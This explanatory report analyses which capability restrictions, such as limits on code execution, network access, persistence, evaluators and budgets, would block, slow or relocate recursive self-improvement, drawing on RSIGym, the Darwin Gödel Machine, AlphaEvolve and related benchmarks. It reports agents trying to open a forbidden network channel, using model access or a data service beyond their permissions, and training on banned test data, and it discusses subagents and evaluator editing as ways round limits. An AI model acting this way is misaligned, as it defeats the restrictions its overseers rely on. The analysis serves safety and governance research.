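# Which capability restrictions on AI systems also block recursive self-improvement

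## What self-improvement needs and what it means to block it

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves itself or helps to build a better system, and later rounds of improvement start from the result. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes it as an AI designing a better AI, which then designs a better one. Conitzer writes that the idea was abstract and futuristic until recently, but AI companies are now starting to pursue it.

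Developers and governments restrict what AI systems can do. A company may deny an agent access to the internet, keep a model on guarded servers, or train it to refuse certain research. A government may limit who can buy advanced chips. Most of these limits exist for reasons other than blocking self-improvement, such as preventing theft or misuse. Whether any of them would also stop an AI system from improving itself depends on what the system needs to do so, which varies a good deal with its method.

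### Models, harnesses and agents

A *model* here means a large neural network that takes in text and produces text. Its behaviour depends on its *weights*, which are numbers, usually billions of them, learned in training. The weights normally stay fixed after training, so a conversation with the model doesn't change them.

The *harness*, or scaffold, is the software around the model, including the instructions the model reads before a task, the tools it can call, the files where it stores notes, and the code that runs it repeatedly until the task is finished. The model and harness together make an *agent*. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, counts a model as an agent when it runs in a loop with tools and memory, but not when someone invokes it once.

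A harness consists of ordinary text and code, so anyone with access, including the agent, can edit it. Weights are harder to edit directly, because nobody can look at billions of numbers and see which ones to alter. Changing them usefully takes a *training pipeline*: the data, code, settings, reward signals (scores that steer training towards some outputs and away from others) and computing jobs that turn a design into a trained model. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) also distinguish agents that update the model from those that update the harness. They find that model updates are slower but consolidate gains across many tasks, while harness updates are faster and easier to undo.

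### From a better answer to a better improver

An agent that writes a program, runs it, sees an error and repairs it has improved the program but not itself. In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) class this as refining an output, even if someone saves the repaired program, because nothing the agent will reuse has changed.

Now suppose the agent also adds a line to its own instructions reminding it to check for that kind of error. This does change the system. If the harness discards the line when the session ends, the improvement doesn't carry over. If the next session loads the line, the next round of improvement starts from a better system, which makes the process recursive in a weak sense. It is recursive in the strong sense only if the changes that survive also make later rounds more productive, so that the agent gets better at finding improvements as well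 as at its tasks.

Liu and colleagues write a single round as Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ; Φₖ), where X is whatever the round modifies, Φ is the feedback, and I is the *improver*, the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. Weak recursion needs only that each round starts from the previous round's result, so the improver can stay the same. Strong recursion also needs the improver itself to change and become better at improving X. Knowing which part of the agent changed is not enough to tell which kind of recursion occurred. As *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) points out, weights, memory and code do not correspond to fixed levels of evidence.

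Suppose each round of self-improvement adds 2 points to a score, so that ten rounds add 20. If each gain is instead 10% larger than the last, ten rounds add about 32, and the gains keep growing. If each gain is 10% smaller than the last, because the easy fixes go first, ten rounds add about 13, and the total gain can never exceed 20. Exponential growth therefore requires the improver to get better faster than the remaining improvements get harder to find, though *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, treats it as what follows once a system can improve its own ability to improve.

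A rising score alone does not show which of these cases has occurred. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a paper about robots, therefore proposes separate tests for whether the system acts better, whether its new procedure trains learners better, and whether the improved improver can improve itself. Both sides of each comparison get matched learners and the same budget. Another control withholds what the improver learned from earlier repairs, to test whether that knowledge explains the improvement.

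People use the term "recursive self-improvement" in different ways. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves it for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and says that the company is not there yet. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) notes that in work on software agents, people now also apply the term to loops that improve prompts, tools or memory while the model stays frozen. Such loops are an ordinary engineering technique, though no system yet meets Anthropic's definition. This report uses the broader meaning, which covers improvements that persist and feed into later rounds, and marks where the stronger sense applies. The broader meaning is more useful for judging restrictions because a limit that stopped only the fully autonomous version could leave most of the process running.

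### Who decides what counts as better

Every round needs an *evaluator*, which scores each proposed change and so determines whether it is kept. The evaluator may be a test suite, a benchmark, another model or a person. Chen and colleagues base their main distinction on the evaluator. *Bounded self-refinement* improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator, and it converges. *Open-ended* self-improvement also changes the criteria or the improvement process itself, with no fixed standard outside the loop to constrain it. Nearly all the papers in their survey study the bounded kind, mostly with a person auditing the results.

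A practical reason to keep the evaluator out of an agent's reach is that the agent could otherwise raise its score by changing the evaluator. *The Autoresearch Pattern* (2026), a blog post, describes a popular set-up in which an agent may edit only one file, a fixed evaluator scores each edit, and the score determines whether the edit is kept. The post argues that an agent able to edit the evaluator would eventually do so, because that is easier than getting better.

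A fixed evaluator does not rule out strong recursion, though. *Dalek* (2026) describes STOP, a 2024 system by Eric Zelikman and colleagues. STOP starts with a program that improves other programs, judged by a utility function (a formula that scores them), and then feeds that program to itself. The model's weights and the scoring stay fixed, but the improver changes. With GPT-4 as the underlying model, average performance rose from one iteration to the next, while with weaker models it fell. Locking the evaluator therefore limits the direction in which a system can improve and caps it at what the score can measure, but the improver can still get better at its work. The STOP result also suggests that whether the loop produces improvement depends on the underlying model.

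People have often done the evaluating, even in systems that looked autonomous. Ren and colleagues cite EURISKO, a 1980s program by Douglas Lenat that generated and rewrote its own problem-solving rules. Its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted its output and pruned the bad rules by hand.

### Good's argument and the inputs it leaves out

The classic argument for expecting runaway improvement comes from a 1965 passage by the mathematician I. J. Good, which Yampolskiy (2015) quotes. Good imagined a machine that surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that this would bring about an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind, so the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

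The step from general superiority to superiority at design is sound, but design is only part of the job, and the passage leaves out the rest. A design changes nothing until someone or something turns it into code, gathers data, runs it on computers, checks that the result is better and puts it into use. Self-improvement therefore needs six inputs: ideas, code, data, computing power, an evaluator, and the authority to keep a change. Authority here means the permission or the practical ability to make the next round start from the new version. Capability restrictions work by taking away one or more of these inputs.

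Different routes to self-improvement need different amounts of each input. On the *harness route*, an agent rewrites its own harness while its weights stay fixed. This takes little computing power, only enough to run the model and test the result. It is less clear how much this route can improve the agent. *Dalek* cites a comparison in which automatic harness changes did not consistently beat letting the model spend more computation on each task, given equal budgets.

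An agent on the *retraining route* changes its own weights, or those of a copy, by preparing training data or directing training runs. Liu and colleagues trace this to methods such as STaR, in which a model writes out chains of reasoning and then trains on the ones that pass a filter.

In the *successor route*, AI agents inside a developer do research and engineering that goes into the next model. That model is their *successor* even if it shares none of their weights. This route uses *research compute*, the computing power a developer spends on experiments rather than on final training runs or serving customers. People remain involved. At Anthropic, according to the company, they still choose which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach.

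That leaves the *advice route*, where a model only produces text, and people or other programs carry out what it suggests. Anthropic's staff worked this way with early chatbots, copying snippets of generated code into their text editors.

| Input | Harness route | Retraining route | Successor route | Advice route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | The agent's reading of its own failures | The agent's choice of examples and settings | Agents and staff | The model's text |
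| Code | Instructions, tools, control code | Training scripts | The developer's codebase | Whatever the recipient writes or runs |
| Data | Logs of past tasks | New training examples | Large training sets, experimental results | Whatever the recipient shows the model |
| Computing power | Enough to run the model | Enough to train it | Research compute and a final training run | The recipient's |
| Evaluator | Tests or a benchmark | Tests on tasks outside the training data | Experiments, benchmarks, staff judgement | The recipient's |
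| Authority | Write access to files that the next session loads | The right to start training and put new weights into use | The developer's decision to build the next model | The recipient's decision |

In practice the routes overlap. An agent that works on its developer's next model may also make small improvements to its own harness.

### Why locking up the source code is not enough

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2015 post, *Self-improvement without self-modification*, that a system kept away from its own source code can still improve, for instance by creating other agents or by changing only some part of itself. His *The subagent problem is really hard* shows how creating other agents undermines restrictions in general. If an AI is told to achieve a goal within a set number of computer cycles, it can formally comply but make the limit ineffective by building a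 second AI that has the same goal and no such limit.

Armstrong had in mind a system with its own goals and a motive to get around its limits. None of the four routes needs such a system, because a developer that wants a better model will readily use a restricted system to help build an unrestricted one. Armstrong also attaches the condition that the AI must be able to build the second agent within its restrictions. An AI barred from one particular file could easily do this, but an AI short of computing power might not, because the second agent also needs computing power to run.

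In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) challenges the idea by asking what the "self" refers to. He was writing shortly after the evaluation organisation METR had reported a speed-up in AI development at Anthropic. He argues that each loop relies on an automated signal that stands in for human judgement on one kind of task, and that something has to generate that signal and change it when it stops being useful. Today's agents share the same training, so a closed loop of them tends to converge. He cites an experiment from summer 2026 in which agents received the research questions of unpublished papers and had to design and run their own studies. They could build the scaffolding for a study, but they did not respond to feedback and kept pursuing approaches that had plainly failed.

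He is right that the boundary is blurred, but a process can build on its own gains without having a single self. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines such a process by whether the gains of one cycle add to the capacity for further gains. A research operation made up of agents, people, automated tests and data centres can meet that condition. The paper adds that anyone who claims such a process is autonomous has to specify where people are involved and how much.

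The main disagreement is over how long people will stay necessary. Zitong Yang, who wrote a Stanford dissertation on self-improving AI, told Der Spiegel (2026) in June that algorithmic self-improvement still depends on humans. In the same article, the computer scientist Jeff Clune said that solutions to all the remaining obstacles exist and only need refining. Salvaggio's question matters in practice for restrictions, whoever is right. If people help run the loop, a limit on the model alone does not bind the loop. People can also withhold their judgement for as long as the loop depends on it.

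### A test for restrictions

Three questions decide what a restriction does to a route.

1. Does every version of the route need what the restriction removes?
2. Can something else take its place, and how much worse is the substitute?
3. Does the restriction bind whoever runs the loop?

A restriction *blocks* a route if every version of the route needs the input the restriction removes, nothing can replace that input, and the people or programs running the loop cannot get around the rule. It *slows* the route if a substitute exists but works less well. It *relocates* the route if the work moves to another actor, such as a different company or a person who does by hand what the agent no longer may. It has no effect on a route that never used the input.

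These verdicts can become outdated, because a substitute that fails with this year's model may work with the next one. The difference between GPT-4's results and those of weaker models in STOP suggests this. The effect of a restriction that only slows self-improvement can also range from a nuisance to a delay so long that it amounts to a block for most purposes.

### An agent that edits its own instructions

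An imaginary agent answers customers' questions about their bills. Its harness includes one text file of instructions, which the model reads at the start of every session. Each night the agent reviews the day's mistakes and drafts a new version of the file. A script outside the agent's control then runs the agent with the draft on 100 old questions with known answers. If the agent gets 74 right with the draft and 70 with the current file, the script replaces the current file with the draft, and the agent starts from the new version the next day. This is about the smallest form of the harness route, and it is bounded and recursive in the weak sense.

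*Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) describes something close to this, a simulated robot run by a frozen language model that is allowed to change only the text it reads. Across five runs, the versions it kept passed between 18 and 42 more of 99 held-out trials than the starting version. The system could also rewrite the text describing its method of improvement. It adopted one such rewrite, but repeated runs did not establish that the new method was better. The paper therefore provides good evidence of gains that persist but hardly any evidence of strong recursion.

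Locking up the model's weights would not by itself affect the billing agent's self-improvement loop, and neither would removing every training computer, because the loop never used them. Cutting off the web might deprive the agent of a few ideas.

Removing the agent's permission to change its instruction file may not block self-improvement. If the agent also keeps a notes file that the next session loads, it can write the same reminder there. If it has no such file, an engineer can read the nightly draft and paste it into the instruction file, which turns the harness route into the advice route. A person then does the work, probably more slowly.

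Removing the test script impedes self-improvement more. The agent can still judge its own drafts, but Chen and colleagues cite an influential finding by Jie Huang and others that language models largely cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse. The agent would keep changing the file with no assurance that it was improving it. How well the agent's own judgement can replace the test script depends on the model, so this conclusion is one of those that could become outdated.

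Removing persistence is the only restriction that stops the loop. Before each session, the operator restores the original file and erases everything else the agent has written, including notes, saved code and any messages it left for itself. Every version of the harness route needs some change to survive into the next session, and nothing in this deployment can substitute for that. The agent can still correct an answer while working on it, but it starts every session from the same state. The drawback is that the wipe also erases anything useful the agent had remembered about its customers.

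Even so, the wipe restricts only the operator who performs it. Another company with the same model and a copy of the harness can keep its file. If the operator sends the day's transcripts to the model's developer, and the developer trains on them, the model regains the lessons through its weights. RSIGym is an experiment that tests guesses like these by changing an agent's permissions one at a time.

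## An experiment that changes an agent's permissions one at a time

*RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, October 2026) is the closest thing to a direct test of capability restrictions. It presents an environment in which one AI system, the research agent, tries to improve another, the target, which consists of a model and its harness. The experimenters can change the research agent's permissions one at a time and measure how much the target still improves.

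The research agent is usually a large commercial model such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and the target is usually a much smaller Qwen model. Most runs therefore resemble a small version of the successor route, in which one system does research that goes into another. A model works on itself in only one run.

### Five services and a budget

The research agent works on a simple computer without the specialised chips that training needs. For anything heavy it has to send a request to one of five services:

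- The training service adjusts the target using examples that the agent submits. It uses LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone.
- The inference service runs the target, in its original form or in any trained version.
- The rollout service runs stronger models, whose outputs can become training examples for the target.
- The evaluation service runs the target on a benchmark and returns scores and logs.
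- The sandbox service supplies isolated machines for generating data and testing code.

Every request includes the run's key. Before acting on a request, a service checks the key's permissions and how much money is left. The experimenters can revoke access to a whole service, or lock individual settings within it, without changing the rest of the environment.

In the *Joint* condition, the agent can change the training data, the training settings and the harness, so only the choice of starting model is fixed. In the *Harness* condition, the experimenters revoke the training and rollout services, so the agent can change only the harness code. In the *Data* condition, the training service stays available, but its settings and the harness are fixed, so the agent can change only the training data.

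Each run on a benchmark has a budget of $500, which covers running the target, the stronger models' outputs and training. The research agent's own reasoning does not count toward it, so the budget limits the agent's experiments but not how much it can reason.

### The share of the gap closed

Meng and colleagues used five benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified (repairing faults in real software projects), Terminal-Bench 2.0 (jobs at a computer's command line), AIME (competition mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and SkillsBench (here, tasks from science, office work and finance). The target attempts every task three times. If s₀ is its score at the start, s its score at the end and 1 a perfect score, then

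share of the gap closed = (s − s₀) / (1 − s₀)

With every permission granted, Opus 5 raised the AIME score from 31.67% to 97.78%. That gain of 66.11 percentage points is 96.75% of the 68.33 points needed for a perfect score.

The *RSI-Index* is the average of these shares over the five benchmarks. It is 0 if nothing changed, 1 if the target became perfect and negative if the target got worse. In the Joint condition, Opus 5 scored highest of the six research agents, at 0.4809, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored lowest, at 0.2079. The target improved in 29 of the 30 combinations of agent and benchmark.

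The results behind the average vary widely. Opus 5 closed 66% of the gap on GPQA and 40% on SWE-bench, but only 20% on SkillsBench and 18% on Terminal-Bench. The AIME result is also partly due to the target's starting point. The target was a *base model*, trained to continue text but not yet to follow instructions, so its first scores understated what its weights could support. The harnesses that agents wrote for AIME and GPQA also had the target answer each question several times and then combined the answers. This gets more out of the model's existing ability but uses more computation per question, which the index does not take into account.

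### Opening one part at a time

Opus 5 also did the restricted runs on two of the benchmarks. The scores are easier to compare as counts of successful attempts.

| What the agent could change | Target | Change on SWE-bench (300 attempts) | Change on Terminal-Bench (267 attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data, training settings and harness | Base model | +98 | +44 |
| Training data only | Base model | +6 | −5 |
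| Training data only, no network | Base model | Not run | −7 |
| Harness only | Instruction-tuned model | +50 | +32 |

The two Data runs with network access are indistinguishable from no change. Assuming the attempts are independent, chance alone would typically make two evaluations differ by about 7 successes on Terminal-Bench and 9 or 10 on SWE-bench. The harness-only gains of 0.167 and 0.120, on a scale from 0 to 1, are far too large for chance to explain.

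Revoking the training service, which fully closes the retraining route in this environment, did not stop the target from improving. The agent read logs of failed tasks and rewrote the code around the model. Across the study, the rewritten harnesses for SWE-bench checked the target's edits before submitting them, and those for Terminal-Bench recovered from truncated output and detected when the target was stuck in a loop.

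The table does not show how much of the Joint gain came from the harness, because the harness-only runs used a different target, a Qwen model that already had instruction training. Small tests within the Joint runs suggest that a better harness helps the base model too. With the base model's weights unchanged, Opus 5's harness raised Terminal-Bench successes from 6 to 10 out of 30 in a development test, and the harness from the research agent built on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash raised the SkillsBench score from 0.023 to 0.114.

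Training can help, despite the weak results of the Data runs. In the DeepSeek agent's Joint run on SWE-bench, an early version of the target produced malformed tool calls. The agent diagnosed the problem and trained a later version that scored 0.600 in development, against 0.344 for the untrained weights under the same harness. But in eight of ten comparisons within Joint runs, the more heavily trained candidate scored lower. Several agents responded by making the updates lighter, which is harder to do when someone else has fixed the settings. This may partly explain why data alone achieved so little.

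A further run tested whether an agent can improve a harness that people have already developed. Opus 5 started from an existing framework, DeepSeek Harness, and kept the target's weights fixed. The target's Terminal-Bench score rose from 30.34% to 40.82%, and it solved 26 tasks on all three attempts, up from 15. Most of the gain came from the first rewrite, and later versions scored about the same. If the process were getting better at making improvements, later rewrites would produce larger gains, but one run is weak evidence either way.

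### The network and the budget

Meng and colleagues repeated the Data condition on Terminal-Bench with the agent's computer offline. The agent's sandboxes could reach only the platform's own services and copies of standard software packages. The agent tried to open a channel that the rules did not permit, but the network block held. It then collected about 2,600 examples and trained nine versions of the target. The version it submitted scored 0.0787, down from 0.1049 at the start.

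The Data run with network access did not improve the target either, so this result is not evidence that cutting the network blocks self-improvement. The connected run ended with 23 successes and the offline run with 21, out of 267 each, so the network can account for at most a trivial difference. A useful test would cut the network in the Joint or Harness condition, where the connected agent did improve the target, but Meng and colleagues did not run one.

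The records of the offline run suggest a different cause. For most of the run, the agent's data mixed the target's reasoning into its answers, and the trained versions learned not to reason. They scored between 0.034 and 0.056 in development while the data set grew from 45 examples to 1,691. After the agent switched to training on the target's own past work, with the reasoning kept separate, the development score rose to 0.101, roughly the target's starting score. Although the agent had no network access, it could still request examples through the rollout service from Opus 5, a large model that contains much of what an agent might otherwise look up.

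Doubling the budget produced mixed results. Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, repeated SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench in the Joint condition with $1,000 each. Three of the four model-benchmark pairs improved on their $500 result, but Astra gained only 7 successes in 300 attempts on one benchmark and 5 in 267 on the other. On Terminal-Bench, Opus 5 spent $869, up from $440, and scored 0.06 lower.

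None of the four runs used up its allowance. The $500 runs also stayed under budget, with spending ranging from 6.5% of the allocation for GPT-6 Sol to 83% for Claude Opus 5.5. These budgets hardly restricted the agents, so the runs cannot show what a tight budget would do. To find out, the experimenters would have to lower the budget until it limited what the agents could do.

Agents may also fail to use extra resources because they stick to their first plan. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, a study by researchers at Tsinghua University and elsewhere, followed 1,338 attempts by agents to train other models, according to Turing Post. The agents raised average benchmark scores from 10.4% to 23.0%, but tried a different training strategy in only about 2% of cases. Giving them two to eight times as much computation for their own reasoning helped on easier tasks but made almost no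 difference on the hardest.

### A model working on itself

In one RSIGym run, Qwen3.8-27B was both the researcher and the starting target. It trained two new versions of itself and compared them on six SkillsBench tasks. The original weights and the version trained on 856 examples both scored 0.58, while the version trained on 472 examples scored 0.75. The model chose the 472-example version, but on all 37 tasks that version scored 0.5626, slightly below the original's 0.5666.

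The model carried out every step of the retraining route, including choosing a winner, but ended up no better than when it started. The weak point was its evaluator, which used only six tasks, too few to distinguish a better model from one that scored higher by chance. The apparent gain of 0.17 vanished on the full set. Nobody had restricted the evaluator, and the model chose the small test itself. The same failure would be likely if an operator allowed an agent only a few evaluations.

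The same group had tried something similar in *RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark published in July. An agent running on Kimi K2.6 prepared training data for the same model. Over successive attempts, the trained versions improved from 8% to 21% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks, but the model scored 33% without this training.

As a check, the agent trained a version on a single tiny example, which should have changed almost nothing, and that version scored 22%. Part of the shortfall may therefore come from how the test ran the trained versions, or from chance, rather than from bad training data. In both cases, the target model was already capable and instruction-trained. The large gains elsewhere in RSIGym came mostly from strong agents working on a base model, which has much more room to improve.

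### What one round cannot test

Every RSIGym configuration is a single run. My chance calculation above covers only the luck of the final evaluation.

The experiment tested the single-permission conditions with one research agent on two benchmarks. A second run by the same agent could also differ from the start, since the agent could use different data, try different harness ideas and choose something else to submit.

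The agents could also run development evaluations on the benchmark tasks used for the final score. They were not allowed to train the target on those tasks, and audits of the reported runs found no sign that they had. But a harness can be tuned to the quirks of those 89 tasks without training the target, so the gains may overstate how much better the targets would do on new work. Meng and colleagues stopped and excluded one other run because the research agent had used model access outside its permissions.

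RSIGym did not run a second cycle, which is its largest gap for the question of restrictions. The target improves during a run, but the research agent does not change. RSIGym therefore measures how much a permission adds to the gain within one round. A restriction that halves that gain might slow a recursive process a little or stop it from compounding, and these data are not enough to determine which. Testing for recursion would require a matched comparison of the kind proposed for robots, with the improved system acting as the researcher.

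### Benchmarks that hold one component fixed

Other benchmarks fix part of the system by design, and some of their results conflict with RSIGym's, most clearly on training data. In *RSIBench-Data*, the agents worked on the same base model as in RSIGym's Data condition and could not change the harness or the training code. The best of them still raised the model's score from 12% to 46% on SWE-bench Verified and from 1.12% to 20.22% on Terminal-Bench.

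These agents had one important extra permission, which was to adjust an approved list of training settings that RSIGym's Data condition fixed. The harnesses and research agents also differed, and the very low starting score on Terminal-Bench suggests that the base model could barely operate its harness there, a problem that good examples could fix quickly. RSIGym therefore doesn't show that an agent confined to training data is harmless, since whether that confinement works seems to depend on details as small as whether the agent can set the learning rate.

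*RSIBench-Data* also shows that the rounds are unreliable. A later attempt beat the first in 14 of 24 settings. But of the 23 runs that continued after reaching their best score, 18 ended on a worse attempt and the other 5 only matched that score. Each attempt trains the original model afresh, so only the agent's record of past attempts carries over. Progress then depends on an evaluator that can recognise the best version and on permission to keep it.

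The main thing missing from RSIGym's harness experiments is a test on tasks the agent has not seen. AutoHarnessBench, a project by Essam Sleiman and colleagues, is designed to include one. Its agents search for better harnesses around fixed weights, with feedback on public tasks and a separate evaluation on held-out ones. In *Self-Harness* (2026), three models revised their own harnesses without help from a stronger model, and their pass rates on held-out Terminal-Bench tasks rose from 40.5% to 61.9%, from 23.8% to 38.1% and from 42.9% to 57.1%. These results make it less likely that RSIGym's harness gains come only from familiarity with the tasks. *HarnessDev* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also treats building and revising a harness as a model ability that should be tested separately.

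*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a different restriction. An agent gets four hours on one powerful chip to rewrite a research project's training code. The experimenters then keep only the code, discarding everything else, including any weights the agent trained and any notes it made. They run the code from scratch for up to twelve hours and score the result with an evaluator the agent never had access to. Better training code matters for recursion because every later training run can use it, including the run that produces the next agent.

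Chi and colleagues use a scale on which the project's original code scores 0.1 and a perfect result scores 1. The mean over 290 attempts was 0.166, and the best system, Opus 5, averaged 0.250. More than two fifths of the attempts made the code worse. The scale is harsh, since a perfect result on some tasks means zero prediction error, which no real model could reach. Even so, most agents avoided the deeper part of the job, which was changing how the model learns. Of the 263 submissions the researchers could classify, 141 changed only how the run went, such as its length or settings. The 122 that changed how the model learns averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the rest, though stronger systems made more of these attempts.

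Higher reasoning effort raised the share of such submissions from 8% to 64% and the mean score from 0.094 to 0.196. So an agent that can pass on only code and cannot see the evaluator still sometimes improves what a successor would inherit, and does so more often at higher reasoning effort.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) fixes little except the evaluation. An agent receives a small base model, one chip for ten hours and internet access, and has to build the whole training process itself. In March 2026 the best agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, reached an average of 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the base models and 51.1% for the versions their developers had trained for release. Much of the early gain probably comes from teaching a model to answer in the right format, since just showing the base models a few worked examples raised their score to 18.1%.

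*TrainExplorer* (November 2026) reports newer scores for three of the four base models. On Qwen3-4B, an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol reached 36.48%, compared with 44.81% for the developer's own version. A conclusion from the older scores that agents cannot yet do this work would have been out of date within a few months.

Rank and colleagues also relied on written instructions for several restrictions, such as a ban on training with test data. An automated judge afterwards flagged 23 violations among the agents added in a later round. Opus 4.6, the top scorer, had 12 flags in 84 runs. In another case, an agent acknowledged a ban on using a certain service to generate data, struggled for hours, and then used it anyway, probably because the instruction was no longer in its context. But when RSIGym revokes access to the training service, the agent's requests fail whether or not the instruction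 is still in its context.

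## Limits on tools and code execution

A ban on tool use by an AI system can cover at least six permissions: running code, writing files that persist, editing its own harness, accessing the network, starting other agents, and keeping memory between sessions. An operator can grant or refuse each one separately, and the routes to self-improvement vary widely in how much they depend on each.

| Permission | Harness route | Retraining route | Successor route |
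|---|---|---|---|
| Running code | Someone has to run the changed agent to score it, but the agent need not do this itself | Needed to start training, unless a person or a service does it | Needed for experiments |
| Writing files that persist | Needed, unless a memory store does the same job | Needed for training data and new weights | Needed for changes to the developer's code |
| Editing its own harness | Needed for new tools and control code; memory can replace it for lessons in words | Not needed | Not needed |
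| Reaching the network | Not needed, beyond calls to the model | Only to reach the training machines | Only inside the developer's own network |
| Starting other agents | Saves time | Saves time | Saves time |
| Keeping memory between sessions | Can replace harness editing | Helps the agent avoid repeating failed runs | Helps, though code and experiment logs also carry results over |

The advice route needs none of the six, because people or other programs do everything except write the text.

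### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are out of reach in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system begins with one coding agent and repeats five steps:

1. A fixed program picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few working offspring.
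2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark runs and proposes one feature to add.
3. The parent adds the feature to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the most promising agents go on to a larger set.
5. Every agent that still works joins the archive, even if it scores below its parent.

The model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the main experiment, stayed frozen throughout. The first agent had only a command line and a file editor. After 80 rounds, the best agent scored 50.0% on SWE-bench, up from 20.0%. A separate run raised the score on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had written themselves more precise editing tools and a routine that attempts a task several times and has a model choose the best solution. They ran in sandboxes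 with time limits and limited network access, which protected other machines but did not stop the agents from improving.

In one control that bears directly on strong recursion, the original agent made all the modifications, so the agent making the changes never improved, although its descendants did. Gains came early and then tapered off, while the full system kept improving. This is more direct evidence than RSIGym's single round that a better agent also makes better changes. It rests on the assumption that skill at benchmark tasks is skill at self-modification. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a later method that judges an agent by its whole line of descendants, because an agent can be good at benchmark tasks without being good at self-modification, or the reverse.

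Without code execution, the loop stops at step 4. The parent can still write a new version, but the system can't test whether it works, and some versions will have broken their own editing tools. Without persistence, every round starts from the first agent, so the system produces 80 one-step variants of an agent that scores 20%. Zhang and colleagues tested a milder restriction, keeping only the latest working version. This system did worse than the full one because one bad change made later improvements harder.

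Without an evaluator, the archive fills with agents that nobody can rank. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) tests a similar loop under this condition. Three models revised their harnesses for Terminal-Bench using only their own judgement. Their average score fell from 68.2% to 67.4%, and GPT-5.4's score fell from 75.3% to 69.7%.

The same experiments give a reason to discount some of the gains reported for such loops. With test results as feedback, five attempts spread over the evolving harnesses solved 79.0% of tasks at least once, but five attempts with an unchanged harness solved 82.0%. On tasks kept out of the search, the average was 63.2% before and after the search. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agents also make several attempts per task, so part of their gain may come from using more computation. The held-out gains in *Self-Harness*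 came from models with much lower starting scores, which suggests that harness changes help most where there is a lot left to fix.

Zhang and colleagues did not let agents edit the archive or the rule for choosing parents. Other systems make more of the loop editable. Hyperagents, which *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) cites, lets the agent edit the modification procedure itself. In AIDE², according to *Compile Once, Run Cheap*, an outer agent rewrites the harness of an inner research agent and keeps the changes that survive testing on held-out benchmarks.

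### AlphaEvolve and Google's own training runs

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, improves programs other than itself. The user supplies an initial program and an evaluation function that scores candidates (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). A controller then prompts a Gemini model to edit an earlier program from a database, including some other good attempts in the prompt. It applies the edit, runs the new program, and stores it with its score.

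The Gemini models in AlphaEvolve need no tools. They only write text, and the controller handles everything else, including running the code. Switching off the models' code-execution tool would therefore not affect AlphaEvolve. A ban on execution has no effect unless it covers every program that automatically runs what a model writes.

AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up the work in a matrix-multiplication routine used to train Gemini. This made the routine 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The optimisation took days instead of the months engineers had needed. AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of the computing power across Google's data centres.

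This is an example of the successor route, since a Gemini model sped up the training of later Gemini models, but the gain per round was small. Halving the training time would take 69 successive cuts of 1%. Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate and said the feedback loop took months. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a core part of the company's infrastructure and a regular tool in designing its next AI chips. It also reported that the payments company Klarna had used the system to double the training speed of one of its largest models.

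Removing code execution has the same effect here as removing the evaluator, because the evaluator works by running the candidate program. Either restriction stops the loop at the first edit. Removing the database of earlier attempts does less damage. When Novikov and colleagues gave the model the original program every time instead, the system could still search, but its results were clearly worse on both problems they tested.

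People also decide whether the improved code goes into Google's production systems, and they set the goals AlphaEvolve works toward. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months learning how to specify their problems so that the system would produce valid solutions.

### Improvement with the control code locked

A natural compromise is to let the agent run code but make its harness read-only. Two systems from 2026 show how much self-improvement this can still allow.

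In *Recursa* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), both the model and the control code stayed fixed. The system could change only its instructions, its skills (packages of instructions and scripts that it loads when needed) and its memory. It attempted a set of tasks, worked out why it failed, edited this material, and kept an edit only if it fixed failures without causing new ones. On held-out tasks from a legal benchmark, the share it completed in full rose from 30.0% to 55.0% with one model and from 35.0% to 46.0% with another. A lock on the control code and tools would not have prevented any of this, because it would have to cover everything the next session loads.

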